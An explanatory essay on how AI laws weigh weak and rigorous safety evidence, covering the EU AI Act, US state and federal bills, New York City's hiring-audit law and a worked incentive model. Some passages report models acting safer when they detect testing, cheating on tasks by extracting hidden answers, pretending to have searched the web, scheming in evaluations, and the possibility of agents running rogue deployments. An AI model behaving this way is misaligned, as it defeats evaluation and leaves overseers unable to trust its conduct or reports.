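# When regulators accept weak and rigorous AI safety evidence equally

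## Safety evidence, assessors and what equal acceptance means

AI safety evidence is anything a developer or an outside body presents to show that an AI system, or the company that built it, meets a safety requirement. It can be one signed page or the record of a long audit by people with access to the company's internal systems. An assessor is an outside body that tests, audits, rates or certifies. Some laws reward safety evidence with a regulatory benefit, such as market entry, a defence against liability or a lower capital requirement. The acceptance rule is the part of the law that sets out which evidence earns which benefit.

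Under equal acceptance, a developer gets the same benefit from weak evidence as from rigorous evidence. Weak evidence could then displace rigorous evidence, because developers would choose the cheapest or most lenient assessors, and assessors who want their business would become more lenient. AI assurance is too new to show whether this happens, so most of the measurements come from older markets, such as those for credit ratings, inspections, audits and school credentials.

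Safety evidence is weak if an unsafe system is likely to produce it too, and becomes more rigorous as that becomes less likely. Suppose half the systems submitted for approval are unsafe, and every safe system passes the check. If 80% of the unsafe systems also pass, 44% of the approved systems are unsafe. If only 10% of the unsafe systems pass, that share falls to 9%.

### From a signed statement to continuous checking

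The weakest evidence in the range is a signed statement in which a company officer declares that the company followed its safety policy. A careless developer can sign as easily as a careful one, so the signature does little to distinguish them. The statement becomes useful later, when someone can check the claim it records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a case where too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety.

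The developer's own tests are more informative because the system has to perform. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish, and the tests may not resemble ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI examined this lack of resemblance in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as a test or a real conversation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real user conversations.

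A model that can tell testing from real use might behave better when someone is checking. A case study by the UK AI Security Institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour in use. The data so far are suggestive at best. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the others. But the two groups were not randomised, and in one episode the model concluded that it was probably in a test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

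Williams and colleagues' remedy is to take real past conversations, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. But one misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times more common than the new method predicted. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will also probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

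When outsiders test a system through its public interface, the developer does not choose the tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access in AI auditing, argues that this "black-box" access is the least an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and anyone can repeat the queries. But an auditor who can only send queries cannot inspect or retrain the model's internals to mount stronger attacks, or read how the company trained it, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Public-interface tests also cannot cover models that have not been released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic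 used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

An audit with internal access can reach those systems. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and re-runs a sample of the company's tests, which can expose selective reporting and gaps between written policy and practice. The evaluation group METR did something close to this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reached a conclusion that no test of a public product could have supported. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

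In its pilot, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, allowed redactions, and held back some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Sampling also has limits. Brundage and colleagues expect a months-long audit to miss secret training runs and sophisticated fraud, and an auditor can be right about a company's flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally.

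Continuous checking addresses the problem that a safety finding can go out of date when a developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or swaps the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest, and certificates that lapse when their stated conditions no longer hold. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the deepest version of continuous checking, which could catch deliberate deception by the company, was not yet feasible.

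### Two developers, one legal status

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, operate under a law that grants a liability defence to any developer that files "an assessment of its safety practices". Alder brings in auditors for several months and gives them internal access. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, very roughly estimate that such work costs $1 million or more. Birch files a signed statement with the results of a few tests it chose itself. The regulator accepts both filings, and both companies get the same defence.

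Alder may have gained something from its million, such as early warning of a fault or the trust of a large customer, but it has gained no extra legal benefit. The regulator could have avoided this result and still accepted both filings by granting a shorter or narrower defence for Birch's statement.

### Cheap is not the same as lenient

"Cheap" does not mean "bad" in that example. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, in place of OpenAI's private data. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's data. The WildChat evidence is cheaper and somewhat weaker, but there is nothing dishonest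 about it.

Leniency means passing a system despite its faults, or grading it more favourably than the facts warrant. It differs from weak testing, which fails to detect the faults. An expensive assessment can still be lenient. Brundage and colleagues use the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. A developer is shopping if it chooses an assessor in the hope of a favourable result, regardless of the fee.

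Even careful evaluations involve judgement calls that leave room for leniency. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. Either estimate would satisfy an acceptance rule that required only "an outside measurement".

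### Gresham's law and the market for lemons

People often compare this kind of problem to Gresham's law, usually shortened to "bad money drives out good". The short form omits a necessary condition, which is that the law makes people accept good and bad money at the same value. Selgin (2003), in *Gresham's Law*, traces the name to Sir Thomas Gresham, who wrote to Elizabeth I in 1558 after earlier monarchs had stripped most of the silver from English coins. Light and heavy coins had the same legal value, and a seller who refused the light ones risked a fine or prison. So buyers paid with light coins and hoarded, exported or clipped the heavy ones, and sellers set their prices expecting to be paid in bad coin.

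Where nobody could compel acceptance, good coins tended to win. Private mints in gold-rush California competed on the quality of their coins, and the less reputable mints failed. The economists Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber called Gresham's law a fallacy in 1986 because good and bad money had sometimes circulated side by side at market rates. Selgin replies that such cases lacked legal compulsion, as in California, where the authorities refused to enforce the federal legal-tender law for paper money. That seems right, and it makes Gresham's law narrower and more useful, because the law then predicts trouble where unequal things have equal legal value.

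Akerlof (1970) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism in *The Market for "Lemons"*, where sellers of used cars know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. If quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*. Prices above 2 do not help, because average quality cannot rise above 1, so no cars are sold.

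Akerlof himself distinguished his lemons problem from Gresham's law on the grounds that car buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, while both parties to a payment presumably can tell good money from bad. Equal acceptance is closer to Gresham's case. The regulator may have read both filings and know that Alder's is far better, yet still has to grant the same defence. More disclosure would help with a lemons problem but would do much less here, where the direct remedy is to change the legal value of the evidence, as Elizabeth did with the bad shillings when she marked them down. AI regulators may well face both problems at once, since developers' public reports often omit outside evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

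The coin analogy is imperfect in one respect, because people hoard heavy coins for their metal but an audit has no equivalent value. If the law gives no extra credit for rigour, developers gain from a rigorous audit only through the faults it uncovers, or through customers, insurers and courts who can understand the result and care about it. If those gains are small, developers never commission the rigorous evidence, but if they are large, the Californian mints are the better comparison.

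### Three effects that can come apart

Crowding out involves three claims, and each needs its own test. The second test relies on back-checks, in which someone independent repeats part of an assessor's work.

| Effect | Would count for it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers switch to weaker evidence | Once a weaker kind qualifies, developers that used to supply rigorous evidence stop, while similar developers outside the rule carry on | The same developers keep supplying rigorous evidence, and the weak kind comes from firms that used to supply none |
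| Assessors lower their standards | Back-checks find more missed faults after clients become free to go elsewhere | Pass rates rise, but back-checks find no more missed faults than before |
| Readers learn less from a certificate | The failure rate of certified systems drifts towards that of comparable uncertified ones | The gap holds or widens |

The comparisons matter because the raw trends can mislead. Rigorous audits could become less common because there are fewer auditors or their fees have risen, and pass rates could rise because systems have become safer.

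In the invented example from earlier, if half of all developers, safe and unsafe alike, use the weak check and half use the rigorous one, 31% of certified systems are unsafe. If everyone moves to the weak check, that share rises to 44%, even though no assessor has changed anything. Auditors can also become less rigorous while every developer keeps using the same type of audit. If the certificate states which check was used, a reader can still tell a 9% risk from a 44% one, however many developers switch.

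### The case for accepting several kinds

The simplest argument for flexible acceptance is the cost of entry. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit they describe costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes weeks to a few months. A small developer that cannot pay may leave the market, or stay outside the scheme and supply no evidence. Accepting a weak test from a developer that would otherwise have filed nothing is an improvement.

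Rules on safety evidence also need a way to accept new methods. A rule written before 2026 with a fixed list of accepted tests could easily have excluded OpenAI's simulation method and kept the prompts that did little better than chance. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance and related work. They found support for standards as a source of consistency, but also complaints that standards constrain the work in practice. Some methods do not suit every kind of system.

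Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, reports that few organisations can assess the most capable models rigorously and securely, and that technical standards for such tests do not yet exist. Its members have an interest in lighter requirements, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much tougher audits, also describe a small pool of experts, many of whom hold shares in the companies they would examine. A mandate for deep audits alone could create a queue or a rush of unqualified auditors.

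These are good reasons to accept many kinds of evidence, but weaker reasons to reward them all equally, since a small developer could still enter with a cheap test and receive a smaller benefit. The best defence of equal treatment is probably that evidence is hard to rank. Simulated deployment forecasts common misbehaviour better than a set of difficult prompts does, but it may be the worse choice for a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A regulator that wants to give a larger benefit for more rigorous evidence therefore has to specify which risk the evidence is about.

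## What AI laws accept as evidence, and what companies have supplied

Alder and Birch got the same defence because the imaginary law required only "an assessment of its safety practices". Real laws are more specific. Whether they give a developer a legal reason to pay for rigour depends on what evidence counts, who picks and pays the assessor, what benefit the developer gets, and whether better evidence earns a larger one.

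### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or recognises faces. Before selling such a system, the company (the "provider" in the Act) must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, which allows the system to be sold throughout the EU.

Article 43 allows two ways to assess whether a system complies with the Act. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of compliance, with no outsider involved. Alternatively, a notified body, a private assessor approved by a national authority, examines the same documents. It can also look at the training data, and it runs its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

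Most high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and for seven of them, including employment, education and credit, Article 43 prescribes internal control alone. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider of face recognition may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If it has applied them only in part, or if none exist, it must use a notified body. The provider picks the body and pays the fee, but a public authority does the assessment when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedures for those products, in which notified bodies have had some serious failures.

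The choice in biometrics is a nearly pure case of equal acceptance. A company can check itself against the standards or pay a notified body to do it, and either way it gets the same mark and access to the same market. A careful buyer could still tell the difference, because the notified body's identification number appears next to the mark. The Act also limits the damage by allowing self-checks in biometrics only where a published standard exists. Providers of hiring or credit software have no such choice, since they all check themselves, and one that commissions a tough outside audit gains nothing for it under Article 43.

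None of this has a track record yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards ran late. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Outside evaluation plays a larger part in the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them for "systemic risk" since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The easiest way to show compliance is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did that year, has to show compliance some other way. Signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests,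 and they choose the evaluators.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to one that has already been evaluated this way. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment, but it can still rely on the code, just as a competitor that spent months with outside evaluators can. Some exception like this is hard to avoid because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it leaves a reluctant developer with little reason to offer them attractive terms.

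### American states: publish, or hire an auditor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on the developer's own documents. A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses outsiders to assess that risk. The report that accompanies each new model must state how much outside evaluators took part. A developer can lawfully report that none did and faces no penalty for skipping outside testing, but a false statement can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's model.

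These two laws give developers no benefit for being assessed, so "equal acceptance" describes them poorly. The laws can affect rigour only through publicity, because customers and journalists can see which developers allow outside assessments.

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had some input into the bill's wording. Birch's signed statement would no longer be enough under the act. But a hasty audit that meets the statutory minimum satisfies the yearly requirement as fully as a thorough one, so the act doesn't reward developers for exceeding the minimum.

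Texas has the closest legal equivalent to the liability defence in the Alder and Birch example. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through a tip from a user, adversarial testing, or an internal review by a company that substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework. The text of the law treats these methods equally, but in practice the defence probably favours companies that test hard, because it protects them only against violations they find.

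### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is trying a voluntary version with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers. Sources disagree about which bill created the pilot because lawmakers passed it in two bills. It first appeared as section 33 of Senate Bill 5, a broad online safety bill that became Public Act 26-15. According to the legislature's analysis of House Bill 5222, section 47 of that bill replaces the earlier section with a substantially similar one (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), so the pilot is now in *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

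The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five assessors. Pluribus News reports in *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* that the pilot runs for four years and that companies that pass can earn a seal of approval. BABL AI, an audit firm that still attributes the pilot to the older act, gives the start date as 1 July 2027. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, stresses that the framework is voluntary.

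How much rigour this adds will depend on what the seal shows. If five assessors with different methods all award the same seal, a company has every reason to look for the most lenient one, and customers cannot see the difference. Naming the assessor and the tests on the seal would make this much harder to exploit. A state policy research institute has to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, which most AI laws do not require. If the institute records pass rates for each assessor and has some of the work repeated, Connecticut could produce the first direct measurements of leniency in AI assurance.

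### California's SB 813, before and after

The first version of SB 813, from February 2025, was far more generous to developers. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version in which private bodies would certify AI systems and a legal presumption might protect the developers of certified models in court. If that version had passed, a certificate from the most lenient body would have given a developer the same presumption as one from the strictest.

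The bill stalled for most of 2025. When it moved again, it proposed a new state commission to oversee IVOs, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. Both the commission and the presumption had been removed by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay market rates but may not tie the fee to the result. The legal benefit is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action.

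That sentence is probably a better design than a presumption, though it looks weaker. A presumption applies regardless of the audit's quality. When an audit is only relevant evidence, the injured party's lawyer can point out, for example, that the auditor spent two days on the job and never saw the model's internals. Nobody has tested whether judges and juries can tell a good AI audit from a bad one. The sentence also covers audits with unfavorable results, which could make developers wary of commissioning one that might find problems.

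The law leaves room for leniency earlier in the process. Each would-be IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The agency must set up procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or departures from proper standards, and IVOs must submit yearly summaries of their methods. But the law requires no back-checks, so an IVO that misses faults through honest error or a generous reading of the results may never attract attention.

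Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. According to the Transparency Coalition, it also bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

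### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would turn outside assessment into a federal duty. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them by size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | None, but must disclose any outside assessment |
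| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published framework. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one, so the audit could penalise developers that write demanding ones, though federal regulations would set minimum contents for the frameworks. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but again the fee may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't need a licence.

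The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Its review includes models that the company uses only internally. It gets unredacted records and must report at least every six months. Critics of the IVO model object that the very large developer still chooses its own IVO.

Several provisions discourage leniency. Each assessment report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves less opportunity to soften it before the government sees it. The responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce, may order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would serve as a back-check. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate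 fix that the developer failed to make. Few of these laws make an assessor's licence depend on whether it was right.

Another provision would weaken an IVO's incentive to be careful, since carelessness would put only its licence at risk. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is presumably there because no small assessor could pay damages on that scale, so few would enter the market without it.

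A developer that complies avoids penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no liability shield, lighter supervision or other benefit for a developer whose evidence is better than the law requires. The bill demands more evidence from bigger companies, but within a tier, the strictest IVO and the most lenient one satisfy the same duty, at least until the lenient one loses its licence.

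The bill would also block states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican lead sponsor, says this would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill could also end the Illinois audit mandate before anyone has learned much from it.

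Six representatives, three from each party, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, with no further action by early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

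OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit mandate on 15 September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is some evidence that large developers can tolerate such a mandate. It is weaker evidence that the mandate is demanding, because OpenAI already lets outsiders test its models and would gain if rivals had to do the same.

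### New York City's hiring-tool audits

The closest thing to outcome data comes from a narrower law, Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor hires and pays the auditor, who must have no stake in the tool.

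The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish this number but sets no minimum. A tool that scores 0.4 is as lawful under Local Law 144 as one that scores 1.0, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to both.

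The rules also let an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of other employers' data, and they let an auditor use test data where there is too little real data. Such audits reveal less about how the tool treats that employer's own applicants, but they count just as much as audits of the employer's own data.

In practice, few employers posted anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from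 it, and the paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

Auditors describe similar problems. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not produced an effective audit regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

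A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller suggests that employers faced little risk of enforcement. The city's consumer protection department received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line did not reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

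That comparison is a kind of back-check on the regulator rather than on an assessor, and the gap is large even if some of the 17 turn out to be compliant. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so the cheapest response for many employers was probably to post nothing and wait.

The case suggests that an acceptance rule has no effect on the quality of evidence if companies can safely supply none. It is weak evidence of crowding out, because hardly any employers published bias audits before the law, so there was little good evidence to displace, and neither the student count nor the comptroller measured how rigorous the posted audits were.

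The published audits may also overrepresent good results. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a rival that stays quiet avoids that risk. For example, an employer that expected to have to post a bad impact ratio on its website had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to its tool.

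### Outside testing that no law required

Frontier developers have often given outside evaluators access without being legally required to. METR's pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was voluntary. In May 2025 Anthropic published the evaluation group Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 at all, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings.

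One reason to do this is that outsiders find flaws. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. A free warning like this is useful to a company about to release a product to hundreds of millions of people, whatever the law says about it.

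The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors are particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the expertise or the data. For example, a developer's own staff cannot easily determine whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The forum adds that when outsiders replicate a company's tests, they often find errors in how the company ran them, and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt.

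Reputation is another possible motive, but the evidence for it is mixed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues believe that the market mostly cannot see such efforts. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. If investors want safety but cannot recognise it, a cheaper imitation will satisfy them nearly as well. The paper argues for independent certification and comes from the Digital Trust Council, so its pessimism about the alternatives is to be expected. Frontier developers may be an exception, since they sell to governments and large companies that have their own experts, and a few specialists and journalists read everything they publish.

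Companies may also be trying to shape the law. Voluntary testing gives a company a stronger argument that a mandate is unnecessary, or that any mandate should match what the company already does. A company may have several of these motives, and the public record does not show how much each one matters.

Developers also set the terms of voluntary access. The forum says its members call in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and the members judge what is useful. METR reported that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and used only simple set-ups, which may have understated what the model could do. And the companies that volunteer are not a random sample of developers.

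Still, these cases count against a strong version of the crowding-out worry, in which developers pay only for evidence the law rewards. They don't show whether developers would keep inviting such tests if cheaper evidence were enough to earn a valuable legal benefit. Most of the testing took place when American law gave no benefit for any kind of evidence, so developers had no legal incentive to choose weak evidence instead. Researchers could usefully follow the same companies after a benefit is introduced to see whether they give outside testers less time and access.

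### Where equal acceptance already exists

| Regime | What counts | Who picks and pays | Benefit | Does better evidence earn more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, biometrics with full standards | Self-check or notified body | Provider | CE mark | No |
| EU, other listed high-risk uses | Self-check | No assessor | CE mark | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Own tests and outside evaluation, with exceptions | Developer | Accepted way to show compliance | No |
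| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Developer's own documents | Developer, if it wants an assessor | Avoids penalties | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Developer | Compliance | Not above the minimum |
| Texas | Feedback, testing or internal review | Developer | Liability defence | Only if it finds more violations |
| Connecticut pilot | Check by an approved assessor | Company opts in | Seal of approval | Depends on what the seal discloses |
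| California SB 813 | Audit to an identified standard | Developer | Relevant in a damages suit | Possibly, if the court weighs quality |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Yearly audit, and a licensed IVO for the largest | Developer | Avoids penalties | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit | Employer or vendor | May use the tool | No |

Equal acceptance is clearest in EU biometrics and in New York City, where weaker and stronger evidence earn the same right. The EU code, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act exclude the weakest evidence, or try to, and then treat the rest equally. Texas accepts methods of unequal rigour, but its defence depends on what they uncover. SB 813 comes closest to letting the quality of evidence matter, because it leaves that question to a court. The problem mostly doesn't arise under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which give developers no benefit for an assessment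 and so no reason to look for an easy one.

Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws with counts of what companies supplied, and those counts show whether an audit exists, not its quality. The RAISE Act starts in January 2027, Connecticut's pilot is due that July, the EU's first high-risk rules follow in December, and California has until January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs. Until then, predictions about how developers and assessors will respond to these rules have to be based on incentives or on markets that have had similar rules for longer.

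## When a developer picks the cheaper evidence: a worked model

Suppose a developer wants approval for one AI system, and the regulator accepts a pass on either of two tests. Approval is worth 100 units of money to the developer. The developer knows whether its system is safe, but the regulator doesn't. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI.

| | Weak test | Rigorous test |
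| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | 1 | 6 |
| Safe systems that pass | 98% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90% | 20% |
| Expected net gain, safe developer | 97 | 89 |
| Expected net gain, unsafe developer | 89 | 14 |

Each net gain is the chance of passing times 100, minus the fee, so a safe developer that takes the rigorous test expects 0.95 × 100 − 6 = 89. Both kinds of developer do better with the weak test, so nobody buys the rigorous one when regulators accept both equally. This happens even if every assessor is honest and keeps its standards fixed. Assessors that lower their standards to win clients would make the problem worse.

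### The fee matters less than the risk of failing

A safe developer gives up 8 by choosing the rigorous test, of which 5 is the extra fee and 3 comes from a slightly higher chance of failing. An unsafe developer gives up 75, of which 5 is the extra fee and 70 comes from its chance of passing falling from 90% to 20%.

A subsidy for rigorous testing therefore wouldn't change the developer's choice in this model. If the government paid the whole fee, an unsafe developer would net 20 from the rigorous test and 89 from the weak one. Even a safe developer would net slightly more from the weak test, 97 compared with 95.

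A developer may prefer the weak test even when it costs more. If its fee rose to 8, above the rigorous test's 6, a safe developer would still net 90 from it and choose it. An unsafe developer would pay up to 76 for it. A larger legal benefit widens the gap between the tests. If approval were worth 1,000 and the fees were unchanged from the original model, an unsafe developer would give up 705 by choosing the rigorous test.

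### What a pass is worth to the regulator

Suppose 700 of every 1,000 systems are safe. If every developer takes the weak test, 686 safe systems and 270 unsafe ones pass. By Bayes' rule, a system that passes has a 686/956, or about 72%, chance of being safe, compared with the 70% the regulator would have estimated before seeing any evidence.

If every developer took the rigorous test, 665 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones would pass, so the probability that a passing system is safe would be 665/725, or about 92%. But 35 safe systems would fail instead of 14.

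### A bonus for rigour

Now suppose the regulator adds a bonus *B* for passing the rigorous test. A safe developer switches to the rigorous test if 0.95(100 + *B*) − 6 is more than 97, which requires *B* to be above about 8.4. An unsafe developer stays with the weak test as long as 0.20(100 + *B*) − 6 is less than 89, which holds for any *B* below 375.

The range is wide for two reasons. An unsafe developer gives up about nine times as much by switching as a safe one does (75 against 8), and it collects the bonus only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for a safe developer. A bonus of 20 sorts developers the same way as a bonus of 200, so the regulator doesn't need precise figures. Cutting the benefit of a weak pass from 100 to a little under 92 would also sort them this way.

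But sorting developers is different from keeping unsafe systems out. Per 1,000 systems, the results are:

| Rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Share of approved systems that are safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal acceptance | 686 | 270 | 72% |
| Bonus between 8.4 and 375 | 665 | 270 | 71% |
| Only the rigorous test accepted | 665 | 60 | 92% |

With the bonus, every system with a rigorous pass is safe and every system with a weak pass is unsafe, but the bonus doesn't block any unsafe systems. Customers who can see which test a system passed can act on that. The regulator can see it too, but it has promised to honour weak passes. If it breaks that promise, developers of unsafe systems will move to the rigorous test.

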